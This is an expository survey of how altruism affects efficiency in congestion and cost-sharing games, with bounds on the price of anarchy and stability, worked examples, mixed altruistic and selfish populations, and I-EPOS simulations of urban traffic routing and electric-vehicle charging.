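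In cost-sharing games the loss can be far larger. Suppose ten firms share a data line that costs 20, so each pays 2, although a line that costs 1 would serve all of them. A firm that moves to the cheap line alone pays 1 and saves 1. The other nine still cover the whole 20, so total spending rises by 1, and at a = 1/2 the firm has no reason to move. Selfish firms would stay only if the expensive line cost 10 or less, while firms at a = 0.9 would stay at a price of up to 100. A full altruist never moves first, whatever the price, because moving alone adds the cost of the cheap line while the group still pays for the expensive one.

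Valid utility games describe situations such as firms choosing sites for their facilities. The group's welfare depends only on which sites are in use, and an extra site adds less when more are already in use. Each agent's payoff is at least what it adds to welfare, and the payoffs never add up to more than the group's welfare. Because agents in these games receive payoffs, the price of anarchy is the highest possible welfare divided by the lowest welfare in any stable outcome.

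An example by Chen and colleagues shows why altruism makes no difference here. Agent 1 can use site 1 or site 2 and earns 1 at either. Agent 2 can use only site 1 or stay out. If agent 1 is at site 1 and agent 2 stays out, welfare is 1. If agent 1 is at site 2 and agent 2 is at site 1, welfare is 2. But neither move changes anything when made alone, because agent 1 would only exchange one site for another and agent 2 would enter a site already in use. Both agents are indifferent at any altruism level a, so the poor outcome is stable.

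### The proof for congestion games

The bound (5 + 4a) / (2 + a) follows from a smoothness argument, a method that Roughgarden developed for selfish agents and Chen and colleagues adapted to altruists. Chen and colleagues first simplify the game by splitting roads into several pieces, which lets them rewrite any game with straight-line delays so that each road takes as many minutes as there are cars on it.

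For each road, let x be the number of cars on it in some stable outcome and y the number in the best outcome. On a road with x cars, each car spends x minutes, so the road adds x² minutes to the total travel time. The total is therefore the sum of x² over all roads in the stable outcome and the sum of y² in the best outcome.

The first step writes down that no driver wants to switch. An agent at level a in effect minimises its own cost plus a times everyone else's. Joining a road that already has x cars costs the driver x + 1 minutes and delays each of the x others by one minute, which counts as (1 + a)x + 1. Leaving a road with x cars saves x minutes and spares each of the others one minute, which counts as x + a(x − 1). In a stable outcome no driver gains by switching to the route it has in the best outcome, so for every driver

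sum of [x + a(x − 1)] over its current roads ≤ sum of [(1 + a)x + 1] over its roads in the best outcome.

A road that is on both routes adds more to the right side than to the left, so including it does no harm.

The second step adds up these conditions for all drivers. Each road appears x times on the left and y times on the right, which gives

sum of [x² + a × x(x − 1)] ≤ sum of [((1 + a)x + 1) × y].

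The right side mixes the two outcomes, because it contains x times y. The third step separates them with an inequality that holds for all whole numbers x and y from zero up:

((1 + a)x + 1) × y − a × x(x − 1) ≤ (5 + 4a)/3 × y² + (1 − a)/3 × x².

Combining this with the second step gives

stable total ≤ (5 + 4a)/3 × best total + (1 − a)/3 × stable total.

The last step moves the final term to the left side, which becomes (2 + a)/3 × stable total. Dividing by the best total gives the bound. The three drivers reach this bound exactly at a = 1/2. Each bridge has two cars when the drivers take the long routes and one when they take the short routes, so x = 2 and y = 1. Each street has one car either way, so x = y = 1. In both cases, the two sides of the third inequality are equal.

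The proof uses only one possible switch per driver, and it still works if the no-gain condition holds on average. It therefore also covers drivers who choose at random and programs that keep adjusting their choices without reaching an equilibrium. It applies to such a program if, in the long run, the program does at least as well by its own objective as it would have done with any single fixed choice. This partly answers the worry that agents with limited computing power may never find an equilibrium.

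*Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games* (2017) later derived the same formula, (5 + 4a) / (2 + a), as a special case of a general bound for agents who misjudge congestion. The bound applies because, in a game with straight-line delays, an agent at level a behaves like a selfish agent who counts every other car as 1 + a cars.

### Where altruism improves the worst case

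In the town with four cars, every agent picks one resource from the same list. Selfish drivers there reach 4/3, the worst case for games of this kind. Full altruists in such a game always end up at the best outcome. Each extra car on a road adds at least as much to the total as the one before, so whenever the total is not as low as possible, some driver can lower it by moving alone.

This result requires that all agents have the same options. Bilò notes that if each agent uses a single resource but agents have different resources to choose from, the worst case is the same as for congestion games in general.

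It also requires that each agent settle on one option rather than choosing at random. Suppose two drivers each toss a coin to choose between two identical roads. Half the time they choose the same road and their travel times total 4 minutes. Otherwise the total is 2 minutes, which is the best possible. The average total is therefore 3 minutes. Neither driver can improve on this alone, however altruistic, because the other is equally likely to be on either road. With m drivers and m roads, the ratio of the average total to the best possible total is 2 − 1/m, which approaches 2 as m grows, at every level of altruism.

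Altruism also helps when each agent is a negligible part of the traffic. Chen and colleagues give an example with two roads. The travel time on the first, in minutes, equals the share of traffic using it, so it takes one minute if everyone uses it. The second always takes 1 + a minutes. At altruism level a, all the traffic stays on the first road, and the average trip takes one minute. The average is lowest when a share of (1 + a)/2 uses the first road. At a = 1/2, that is three quarters of the traffic, and the average trip takes 0.94 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 1.07.

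Drivers no longer get trapped on the long routes if traffic consists of many tiny agents. If a thousand cars replace each of the three drivers, and each car causes a thousandth of the delay, the first car to return to the short route needs about 8 minutes instead of 14. It also slows the others less than it did on the long route, so it switches for any value of a. City traffic is probably closer to this case than to three drivers on three bridges. The rise from 2.5 to 3 matters more where a few large agents share each resource, such as data centres on one power line.

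### The best stable outcome

If altruists accept more outcomes as stable, the best stable outcome should be better, and the bounds on the price of stability do fall as altruism increases. Chen and colleagues show that the price of stability is at most 2 / (1 + a) for congestion games with straight-line delays.

Their proof uses a potential, a number assigned to each outcome that changes with every switch by exactly as much as the switching agent's own objective. The outcome with the lowest potential is stable because no switch can lower it further. If the delay on a road equals the number of cars on it, a road with x cars contributes (1 − a) × x(x + 1)/2 + a × x² to the potential. This is between (1 + a)/2 × x² and x², where x² is the road's contribution to the total delay. The outcome with the lowest potential therefore has a total delay of at most 2 / (1 + a) times its potential. That potential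 is no higher than the potential of the best outcome, which is no higher than the best outcome's total delay. At a = 1 the potential equals the total delay, so the best outcome has the lowest potential.

Bilò later found the exact price of stability, which in terms of a is (√3 + 1) / (√3 + a). It falls from 1.58 for selfish agents to 1.22 at a = 1/2 and 1 at full altruism. The earlier bound gave 2, 1.33 and 1 for the same cases. From selfishness to full altruism, the price of stability falls by 0.58 while the price of anarchy rises by 0.5.

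For cost sharing, Chen and colleagues prove that the price of stability, which is the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, is at most (1 − a) × H_n + a, where a is the degree of altruism and H_n is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. With ten agents, this bound falls from 2.93 to 1.96 to 1 as a rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1. Over the same values, the price of anarchy, which is the same ratio for the worst equilibrium, rises from 10 to 20 and then has no limit. Full altruists keep whichever data line they start with, even if it is the expensive one.

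The price of anarchy and the price of stability both get worse if agents put others ahead of themselves. In the version of Caragiannis and colleagues, an agent with a weight of 3/4 on the others' costs counts a minute of someone else's time as three of its own. The price of anarchy is then 5 and the price of stability 1.73, and both grow without limit as the weight approaches 1. Unequal concern also worsens the price of anarchy. Bilò proves that it is 17/3, or about 5.67, when agents may care about some agents and not others, but never more about anyone else than about themselves.

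### Altruism towards a recommended outcome

The three drivers get stuck because each protects the others' current routes, which are bad. *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games* (Bilò and Vinci, 2024) studies altruists who instead avoid getting in the way of the choices publicly recommended to the others. If the recommended choices together produce the best outcome, the price of anarchy is (5 − 2a) / (2 + a), which falls from 2.5 at a = 0 to 1.6 at a = 1/2 and 1 at a = 1.

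Suppose someone recommends the short routes to the three drivers. A's long route uses bridges B and C and street B, so it would add 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 minutes to the trips recommended to the others, while A's short route would add nothing. Switching to the short route also saves A a minute, so A switches for every value of a, and the drivers are no longer stuck on the long routes.

To use the method, someone must first find a good outcome to recommend, which can be hard in a large network. If the recommended outcome costs 10% more than the best one, the bound also rises by 10%. The bound covers agents who could follow the recommendation but may prefer another route because they still put some weight on their own cost.

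### How firm the worst case is

Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, ask how strongly agents prefer to stay in a bad stable outcome. They study selfish drivers who pay tolls, but their model also covers uniform altruism, since an altruist acts like a selfish driver who pays a toll of *a* times the delay it causes others. They prove that when a game reaches the price of anarchy of its class, every agent is indifferent between its current choice and its choice in the best outcome. A small incentive could then start to move agents away from the bad outcome.

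The three drivers are indifferent in this way at a = 1/2, but agents can also strictly prefer their choices in an outcome that is almost as bad as the worst case. If the same drivers are full altruists (a = 1), each strictly prefers the long route, because switching alone would raise the total by a minute. The total is still 2.8 times the best, close to the limit of 3. Hill and colleagues measure the strength of this preference by the stability margin, which is the amount by which each agent would be worse off if it alone switched, added up over all agents and divided by the total cost. Here it is 3/42, or about 0.07. Adding a margin S to the no-gain conditions in the smoothness proof lowers the bound to (5 + 4a) / (2 + a + 3S), which for these drivers is exactly 2.8. A large margin therefore rules out a very bad outcome, but a small margin still allows a large loss.

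*Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) proves that more altruism can lower the group's payoff only if the equilibria involved fail a stability condition stricter than Nash equilibrium. This limits the harm as long as the group stays with one equilibrium while altruism rises, but it doesn't rule out a jump to another. In the three drivers' town, the short routes take 15 minutes and the long routes 42 at every a, and more altruism only makes the long-route outcome stable as well.

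The bounds also require that the delay formula contain no negative terms. A road that takes 0.1 minutes with one car and 1.1 minutes with two has a positive and rising delay, but its formula, x − 0.9, has a negative term. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that with such roads the price of anarchy has no limit, even for two agents with two options each. A formula fitted to measured delays can easily contain a negative term, so an engineer can't assume that the worst case in a real network is 2.5 or 3.

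A price of anarchy of 3 also doesn't mean that full altruists usually do worse than selfish agents. The worst game differs at each level of altruism, and the bound doesn't measure how likely agents are to face that game or to end up in its worst stable outcome. In 2014 Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic real-world study of whether altruism makes such outcomes better or worse.

The bounds also don't measure how evenly the burden is shared. When the three drivers all take the long route, each spends 14 minutes, so the burden is as even as on the short routes. In the town with four cars, the worst stable outcome improves as altruism increases, from four trips of 4 minutes to three of 3 and one of 4, and then to two of 2 and two of 4. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.06 and then 0.17, although no trip takes longer than the original 4 minutes.

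## Proofs and simulations for groups that mix altruistic and selfish agents

So far every agent has had the same altruism level, but on real roads the levels would differ. For example, a manufacturer could program self-driving cars to be fully altruistic (a = 1) while human drivers kept looking for the fastest route (a = 0). Most research on mixed groups focuses on these two extremes and the effect of increasing the altruistic share of the traffic, f.

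The proofs mostly treat traffic as a continuous flow in which a single car is negligible. Selfish drivers compare routes by travel time, while altruists compare them by marginal cost, which is the travel time plus the delay that one more car causes for everyone else on the road. If a road takes t(x) minutes when it carries traffic x, its marginal cost is t(x) + x × t′(x), where t′(x) is the rate at which travel time increases with traffic. A road that takes 2x minutes has a marginal cost of 4x, so altruists treat it as if it were twice as slow. If a road always takes the same time, its marginal cost equals its travel time.

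### Parallel roads open to everyone

Altruists help most reliably when all drivers choose among the same separate, parallel roads between two places. Chen and Kempe (2008) first studied this case in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, and Chen and colleagues included their results in the later journal article. On such roads, a larger share of altruists always improves the worst stable outcome. Brown and Marden later proved that altruists never raise total travel time on any set of parallel roads, so the benefit extends beyond the worst case.

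The town with four cars shows how few altruists may be enough.

| Full altruists among the four | Worst stable total | Price of anarchy | Altruists' trips | Selfish drivers' trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1.33 | none | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 13 | 1.08 | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

When two altruists take the wide road and stay there, the two selfish drivers have the narrow road to themselves, and the total is as low as possible. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (2011) also reports a drastic improvement when a single player in a routing game becomes altruistic.

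Chen and colleagues prove a general bound for games of this kind, in which finitely many agents each pick one resource from the same list and delays grow linearly. The price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2f) / (3 − f), where f is the fraction of altruists. This bound falls from 1.33 with no altruists to 1.2 with half and 1 with only altruists. The proof separates resources used by at least one altruist from those used only by selfish agents. A resource with an altruist on it never has more users than it would in some best outcome, because the altruist would otherwise have left. Any overcrowding is therefore on the resources used only by selfish agents, which account for at most 2(1 − f) / (2 − f) of the total delay, or two thirds when f is 1/2.

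If every agent instead has a = 1/2, the price of anarchy is 1.14. That is lower than 1.2, but 1.2 is only an upper limit, so the comparison doesn't prove that concentrating altruism in half of the agents is worse than spreading it evenly.

The guarantees weaken quickly for other games. When agents need several resources at once, Chen and colleagues prove only that the price of anarchy is at most (5 + 2h + 2l) / (2 − h + 2l), where h is the highest altruism level in the group and l the lowest. The bound is 7 for a mix of full altruists and selfish agents, compared with 2.5 if all are selfish and 3 if all are altruists. They don't show that any game reaches 7. Chen and Kempe's bound of 1/a for continuous traffic also covers drivers with unequal altruism levels, but a is then the lowest level among them, so there is no finite bound once some drivers are fully selfish.

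### Three roads on which altruists do harm

*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) uses a "perversity index" to measure how much harm altruists can do. The index is the total travel time in the worst stable outcome of the mixed group, divided by the total in the same network if everyone were selfish. The paper studies series-parallel networks, which are built from single roads by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. Altruistic and selfish drivers may have different routes available.

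A small example has three roads. Half of the traffic is altruistic and half is selfish.

- The middle road takes 2x minutes, where x is the share of all traffic on it, and anyone may use it.
- One side road always takes 1 minute, and only the selfish half may use it.
- The other side road always takes 2 minutes, and only the altruistic half may use it.

Suppose first that the altruists behave selfishly. They use the middle road, which takes 1 minute when it carries half of the traffic. The other half uses the side road, which also takes 1 minute. Everyone travels for 1 minute, and no other division of the traffic has a lower average travel time.

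If these drivers act as altruists instead, they are willing to move from the middle road to their side road, because both have a marginal cost of 2 (4 × 1/2 for the middle road). Once they leave, the middle road takes less than a minute, so selfish drivers switch to it from their own side road until all of them are on it and it takes 1 minute again. The selfish drivers gain nothing, the altruists now travel for 2 minutes, and the average rises to 1.5 minutes.

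Brown uses this network, here with numbers for linear delays and an even split, to prove that the harm can reach its theoretical maximum. In Brown's version selfish drivers may use all three roads, but the result is the same because none of them would choose the 2-minute road. The altruists are indifferent here, so the arrangement in which everyone travels for 1 minute is also stable. But the harm doesn't depend on this tie. If the altruists' side road takes 1.98 minutes, they strictly prefer it, and the only stable outcome has an average travel time of 1.49 minutes.

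An altruist on the middle road correctly works out that leaving would speed up the cars around it, but doesn't account for selfish drivers filling the gap. If the selfish half became altruistic too, they would stay off the middle road, since each would add more to total travel time there than the 1 minute they add on their side road. The average would then return to 1 minute.

For delay functions in which the highest power of x is p, Brown proves that the index is at most 1 + p × f when altruists are the minority and 1 + p × (1 − f) when they are the majority. The maximum is 1 + p/2, which occurs at an even split. With linear delays that is 1.5, while the price of anarchy of all-selfish traffic is only 4/3. When altruists make up between one third and two thirds of traffic with linear delays, the total can therefore exceed the all-selfish total by a larger factor than selfish traffic ever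 exceeds the best possible total. Traffic engineers often use delay functions with p = 4, for which the maximum index is 3 and the all-selfish price of anarchy is about 2.15.

The proof for an altruistic minority also shows that any increase in total travel time falls on the altruists. Sekar and colleagues had shown that in a series-parallel network, the selfish drivers as a group never lose time when the others turn altruistic. With linear delays, the marginal cost of a road is at most twice its travel time, so the altruists' trips take on average at most twice as long as when everyone was selfish. If trips took 1 minute when everyone was selfish and a fraction f of drivers turn altruistic, the new average is at most (1 − f) × 1 + f × 2, or 1 + f minutes.

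The same results apply to road tolls, which can make selfish drivers choose routes as altruists would. If some drivers ignore the toll, perhaps because they are rich, the drivers form a mixed group, and Brown's bound limits how much the toll can worsen congestion.

### Conditions under which altruists are sure to help

Hill and Brown (2024) prove in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* that having more altruists never raises total travel time if three conditions hold. The network must be series-parallel, both groups must have the same routes available, and drivers must be free to combine roads in every way the network physically allows. They call a network that meets the last condition Braess-resistant, after Braess's paradox, in which opening an extra road slows everyone down. Under these conditions, having more altruists also never lengthens selfish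 drivers' trips.

The three-road example above violates the equal-access condition. Hill and Brown give a second example, where both groups have the same routes but one combination of roads is forbidden. The following delays reproduce their totals. Two units of traffic cross a town in two stages. In each stage, drivers choose between a variable road, which takes as many minutes as there are units of traffic on it, and a fixed road, which always takes 1 minute. No one may take the fixed road in both stages. There is also a bypass that takes 3 minutes.

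If everyone is selfish, one unit takes the variable road first and the fixed road second, and the other unit does the reverse. Each trip takes 2 minutes, for a total of 4. If one unit is altruistic, the selfish unit can take the variable road in both stages, which still takes 2 minutes. Any route through the town now has a marginal cost of at least 3, so the altruists are willing to take the bypass, and the total rises to 5. Without the ban, the altruists would take both fixed roads in 2 minutes without delaying anyone, and the total would stay at 4. A single turn restriction in a street network could have the same effect as the ban.

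Few cities have a series-parallel street network, so an engineer may want to test whether altruists would do harm in a particular network. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) derives such tests for networks with known delays. Full altruists never do harm if all drivers pass through the same junctions in the same order and choose only among parallel roads between them. They make no difference if every route takes the same time when empty and all delays grow with the same power of traffic, because altruists and selfish drivers then rank the routes identically. For linear delays, the paper also gives a formula that identifies some networks in which the first few altruists do harm.

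In an example network of five routes, one of them a direct road, total travel time rises with the share of altruists until they make up about 5% of the traffic. With the example's delays, counted in minutes, the peak is less than 0.1% above the all-selfish level, a negligible difference for a city. But the altruists take the direct road and need about 18.3 minutes, compared with 13.9 when everyone is selfish, while selfish drivers save about 0.2 minutes each. With a different delay on the direct road, total travel time falls overall as the altruistic share rises from zero to one.

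Yi and Wei prove that central control of the altruistic fleet leads to the same equilibria as letting each altruistic car decide alone, if delays are convex, meaning that each added car lengthens the trip by at least as much as the one before. Their controller takes the human drivers' routes as given, just as each altruistic car does. A controller that accounted for the human response could do better. On Brown's three roads, it would keep its cars on the middle road, because selfish drivers would replace any that left.

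### Mixed groups that never settle

A congestion game always has an equilibrium when all agents have the same altruism level, but it may have none when the levels differ. Hoefer and Skopalik give an example with no equilibrium, in which three selfish agents and one full altruist share two identical resources. Each resource has a delay of 4 with one user, 8 with two, 9 with three and 11 with four.

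With two agents on each resource, the total delay is 32. The altruist switches because that puts three users on one resource and one on the other, which lowers the total to 3 × 9 + 4 = 31. A selfish agent among the three can then cut its own delay from 9 to 8 by moving to the other resource. That restores the even split, the altruist switches again, and the cycle repeats. In this case, the cycle has little effect on the total delay, which only alternates between 31 and 32.

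The trouble comes from how delay grows with the number of users. The second user adds 4 to each user's delay but the third adds only 1, so the altruist prefers to join a resource that is already busy. Hoefer and Skopalik prove that if delays are linear, any mix of altruism levels has an equilibrium, and agents who improve their own objective one at a time will reach one, although it may take a very long time. Convex delays also guarantee an equilibrium if each agent uses a single resource. Convex delays are not enough in road networks, where there may be no equilibrium even with quadratic delays on just two roads. Finding out whether one exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly for every large network. If traffic is a continuous flow, an equilibrium always exists.

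### Who bears the cost

The altruists' trips take twice as long as the selfish drivers' trips, both on the three roads and in the town with four cars once two of them are altruists. The Gini coefficient is 0.17 in both cases, but in the town the selfish drivers save two minutes each, and the altruists take as long as they did when all four cars crowded onto the narrow road. On the three roads, the altruists lose a minute and nobody gains.

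Even when altruism works as intended, it may require some drivers to accept longer trips than others. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of CAVs*, simulated 1,000 drivers who chose daily between a short route that clogs easily and a longer one with more capacity. After 200 days, a centrally controlled fleet of self-driving cars replaced some of the human drivers. If all drivers cared only about their own travel time, each would end up travelling for about 16.4 minutes. The lowest possible average is 14.8 minutes, but it requires about 600 drivers to take the short route, in 12.2 minutes, and 400 to take the long one, in 18.8.

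When the fleet minimised everyone's total travel time (a = 1), it sent all its cars along the long route while it was small. Its passengers' trips took longer than before, and human drivers' trips took less time. With a large enough fleet, average travel time reached its minimum, but the standard deviation rose considerably. Both groups saved time only when the fleet made up nearly all of the traffic. Jamróz and colleagues also tested a fleet that counted only the human drivers' time. When this fleet made up a large share of the traffic, travel times were long and very unequal, which supports the case for altruists who also count their own time.

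*The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents* (Belzner, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) examines who gains when only some agents share. The agents are producers in a market who each choose an amount to produce, between 0.1 and 4. Some may also give away part of their reward, which the others receive in equal parts. These sharers still maximise their own final reward, so they are not altruists in the sense of the formula, but the payments reduce the conflict between agents.

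In the simpler of the two markets, an agent's reward is its own production divided by a power of total production, with an exponent between 2 and 4. With ten agents and an exponent of 2, each earns 0.1 if all produce the minimum and 0.0025, one fortieth as much, if all produce the maximum. Even at the maximum, each agent would earn more if it could produce more. If nine agents stay at the minimum, the tenth does best by producing 0.9, which earns it 0.28 and reduces the others' rewards to 0.03 each.

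Belzner and colleagues ran the simulation with 10, 50 and 100 agents and varied how many of them could share. In each of 100 rounds, every agent tried 100 random choices and shifted its behaviour toward the best quarter of them. Averaged over ten runs, the total reward rose with the number of sharers, especially in larger groups. In both markets, the agents that didn't share earned more than those that did. An agent therefore risks exploitation if it shares, but its refusal to share may contribute to everyone earning less.

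The simulation is better evidence of what sharing does than of whether selfish agents would share. Under the reward formula, giving only lowers an agent's own income, so a perfect optimiser would give nothing. The method always keeps some randomness in the agents' choices, which probably accounts for part of the sharing. The agents also have no memory, so they can't punish a freeloader or build trust. Belzner and colleagues expect that repeated dealings might lead to different results.

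### Whether altruists would stay altruistic

Altruistic agents that can see what others earn have a reason to become selfish. In the four-car town with two altruists, either altruist could cut its trip from four minutes to three by moving to the narrow road. If owners could choose their cars' settings, many would probably choose the selfish one, and the number of cars on the narrow road would rise back toward three or four.

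Software agents need not have that choice, since a self-driving car with a fixed setting doesn't switch to selfishness when selfish cars arrive sooner. Brown asks how a planner should design the way a group of such cars weighs its routes. If the planner could set every vehicle on the road, full altruism would be the natural choice, but Brown's three-road example gives a planner who controls only half of them reason for caution.

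Passengers can still switch to another company, though, and Jamróz and colleagues point out that a robotaxi operator's goal may differ from the city's. In their simulation, a small fleet that minimised only its own passengers' travel time succeeded but left human drivers worse off. When the fleet made up more than roughly a quarter of the traffic, the same selfish strategy shortened trips for both groups, and human drivers gained more than the fleet's passengers. Much of the congestion a large operator causes delays its own cars, so its interest is closer to the group's. The conflict is sharpest for small fleets, and Jamróz and colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary.

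Another option is to pay the agents who make the sacrifice. Hoefer and Skopalik describe a scheme for games in which each agent uses one resource. A central institution asks every agent how much it would mind each option, fills the places that the desired outcome requires with the least total burden on the agents, and sets payments so that no agent gains by exaggerating. A simpler arrangement would work in the four-car town. If each driver on the narrow road pays a driver on the wide road the value of one minute, all four bear a burden equivalent to three minutes. The total stays at 12, and a driver on the wide road no longer gains by leaving it.

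## Simulations of road traffic and vehicle charging

The theorems about congestion assume a delay formula for every road and describe groups that have already reached equilibrium. A real street network has thousands of junctions and traffic lights, and nobody can list its equilibria. Researchers instead simulate the traffic and measure what happens as they vary the cars' altruism level a. Several of these studies use I-EPOS to coordinate the agents, so their results depend partly on how it works.

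### How I-EPOS reaches a joint choice

Each agent in I-EPOS stores a few plans and its own cost for each. Checking every combination of plans is infeasible because ten thousand cars with three routes each have 3^10,000 combinations, a number with 4,772 digits. I-EPOS instead searches for a good combination by arranging the agents in a tree. One agent is the root, and every other agent has a parent. Most studies allow each agent up to two children, and agents without children are called leaves.

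1. Each leaf picks a provisional plan and sends it to its parent.
2. Each parent considers its own plans together with every way of accepting or refusing its children's changes. It provisionally takes the combination that does best by its objective and sends the sum up to its own parent.
3. The root makes the last choice of this kind, which is final. It then sends the new group total down the tree, along with its approvals and refusals.
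4. An agent keeps its provisional plan if every agent above it has approved the change. Otherwise it returns to its plan from the round before.

The rounds repeat until no agent changes its plan. In the tests by Nikolíc and colleagues this took at most 35 rounds.

An agent therefore knows its own plans, the sum of the current choices below it in the tree, and the whole group's total from the previous round. *Holarchic Structures for Decentralized Deep Learning* (2018) stresses that it never learns which other plans the rest could have chosen. Agents pass the sum of their own costs through the tree in the same way, so each can weigh the average of these costs without knowing any other agent's cost.

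The three agents with day and night plans illustrate the procedure. Suppose all are fully altruistic, with A as the root and B and C as its children. In the first round there is no earlier total to respond to, so B and C pick their most even plans, [1, 3] and [3, 5]. A adds [3, 5], and the total is [7, 13], a gap of 6. In the second round B and C both propose to switch. A calculates that the gap would be 1 if only B switched and 0 if only C did. If both switched, as they would without an agent above them, they would overshoot and leave a gap of 5. A therefore approves C's change and refuses B's, and the group reaches [10, 10].

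The result is worse when B is the root. A and C each send [3, 5] up to B, which responds with [5, 2], for a total of [11, 12] and a gap of 1. No agent can narrow that gap alone. B and C could reach [10, 10] by switching together, but C never proposes its switch because it looks harmful against the last total, so the gap stays at 1.

I-EPOS is approximate because each agent passes up only the choice that looks best against slightly outdated totals, so a good combination may never come up for approval. Agents at the bottom of the tree have the least information. According to *Structural Self-adaptation for Decentralized Pervasive Intelligence* (2019), 500 of the 1,000 agents in a binary tree are leaves, which choose without information from below. Giving each agent 14 children lets parents compare more changes at once, but then 928 of the 1,000 are leaves. Because an agent's position affects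 the outcome, researchers usually repeat each experiment with the agents' positions shuffled. Nikolíc and colleagues did so 1,000 times.

The procedure also works outside a simulator. *A Self-Integration Testbed for Decentralized Socio-technical Systems* compares simulated runs with live runs, in which the agents are separate programs exchanging messages over a network. After ten rounds, group costs in the simulated and live runs differed by less than 2%.

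### Four American cities

In *Decentralized Optimization of Vehicle Route Planning*, Davis and colleagues applied I-EPOS to half an hour of morning rush-hour traffic in Manhattan, Duluth, Boulder and Annapolis. They used SUMO, a traffic simulator that moves each car individually through junctions and traffic lights. Cars started where census data show people live and drove to random destinations. Each car could take the shortest route, the route with the highest speed limits, or a compromise between the two.

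The group cost is the variance of street use. To set each car's own costs, Davis and colleagues first ran 100 simulations per city in which cars chose randomly among the three routing methods. They recorded each trip's overhead, which is its duration divided by the time it would take on empty streets at the highest permitted speed. A car's own cost for a routing method is its average overhead with that method.

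They then raised a from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with five runs at each level, for a total of 55 per city. The table compares full altruism with full selfishness.

| City | Cars | Cars per km of street | Variance of street use | Own cost | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 10,000 | 9.3 | −50% | +20% | faster |
| Duluth | 14,000 | 6.5 | −33% | +30% | faster |
| Boulder | 13,000 | 10.4 | −34% | +77% | no clear change |
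| Annapolis | 8,000 | 14.7 | −20% | +66% | no clear change |

The variance fell step by step as altruism (a) increased, more smoothly in Duluth than in Manhattan. Own cost hardly changed until a reached 0.9 and then rose sharply at the last step. Trips became faster only in Manhattan and Duluth, and only at full altruism.

### The jump at the last step

At a = 0.9, a car still does not take a detour that is too long for the benefit it brings to others. At a = 1, the objective no longer includes the car's own interests, so some jump at the last step is to be expected.

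Its size probably comes from the units. Across all the runs, average own cost varied by 0.131 and the variance of street use by only 0.00118. If cars could accept the full 0.131 increase in own cost to get the full 0.00118 reduction in variance, the switching rule would make them do so only when a exceeded 0.131 / (0.131 + 0.00118), or about 0.99. At a = 0.9, own cost still outweighed nearly everything else. The earlier drops in variance probably came from cars that had two almost equally good routes and so gave up little by switching.

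Davis and colleagues tested no level between 0.9 and 1, where most of the trade-off seems to lie, so their results don't show whether cars at a = 0.99 would have kept the faster trips at a lower own cost. In the datasets of Nikolíc and colleagues, where the group cost dominates instead, the trade-off responds best when the group cost has a weight of at most 0.1, at the other end of the scale.

### Balanced streets and faster trips

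Spreading traffic evenly saves time only if crowding is what slows the crowded streets. In the town with four cars, moving two of them from the narrow road to the wide one cuts the total travel time from 16 minutes to 12. If the narrow road always took one minute, regardless of how many cars were on it, the same move would still lower the variance from 4 to 0, but it would raise the total travel time from 4 minutes to 10. An altruist who cares only about the variance would make the move in both cases.

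Davis and colleagues compared fully selfish and fully altruistic drivers in a simulation of the small German city of Eichstätt, varying the number of cars from 100 to 1,500 to test whether the amount of traffic matters. Altruism consistently shortened trips only above a threshold of 400 to 500 cars. The altruists' own cost was higher than the selfish drivers' by a similar amount at every traffic level, so with few cars they made the same sacrifice without consistently shortening trips.

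Davis and colleagues suggest that traffic levels also explain why trips didn't improve in Boulder and Annapolis, but their own figures make this doubtful. Those two cities had more cars per kilometre of street than Manhattan and Duluth, and Annapolis had the slowest trips of all relative to empty streets. Each city may have its own critical point, but Davis and colleagues don't locate it. They also compared street lengths and junction density and found no pattern that separates the two pairs of cities.

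In Manhattan and Duluth, own cost rose by 20% and 30% even though the average trip became faster. This is possible because own cost is a forecast from the earlier runs, in which cars chose their routing methods at random, and it doesn't account for how much better traffic flows once all the cars coordinate. The altruists accepted routes that they had reason to expect would be worse, but the average trip didn't become clearly slower even in Boulder and Annapolis, where own cost rose most.

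Davis and colleagues set the weight on unfairness to zero and didn't report how the detours were spread over the cars, so the average can hide large differences between drivers. Five runs per level is also few, since each run draws new starting points and destinations. The cars chose their routes once, at the start, and couldn't react to a jam. After its first trip, each car picked a new destination and took its preferred route there, so some of the traffic was uncoordinated even in the fully altruistic runs.

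### Charging cars at home

Electric cars compete for power as well as for road space. Many drivers plug in as soon as they get home, which creates an evening peak. *Socio-technical Smart Grid Optimization via Decentralized Charge Control of Electric Vehicles* (Pournaras, Jung and colleagues, 2017) used I-EPOS to move charging to other hours. The study varied the share of cars that took part, while the others charged by habit, but it didn't vary the altruism level.

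The simulation used charging patterns for 2,779 cars, built from a Californian travel survey. Each participating car had four plans. The first charges the car in the period when its driver is least likely to need it, and each further plan spreads the charging over one more period. Own cost is high if the battery is low when the driver is likely to want the car. When the goal was to even out demand, own cost had no effect on the choice of plan, so the participants correspond to full altruists (a = 1).

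| Share of cars taking part | Fall in the standard deviation of demand | Fall in energy cost when that is the goal instead |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30.1% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 51.7% | 21.1% |
| 75% | 63.3% | 31.8% |
| 100% | 61.1% | 42.7% |

These are averages for cars that plan a day ahead. Having half of the cars participate achieved most of the possible smoothing, and the last quarter added nothing. The savings on energy grew in proportion to participation because the study takes electricity prices as given. Each car can then find its cheapest plan without knowing what the others do, and one round of I-EPOS is enough.

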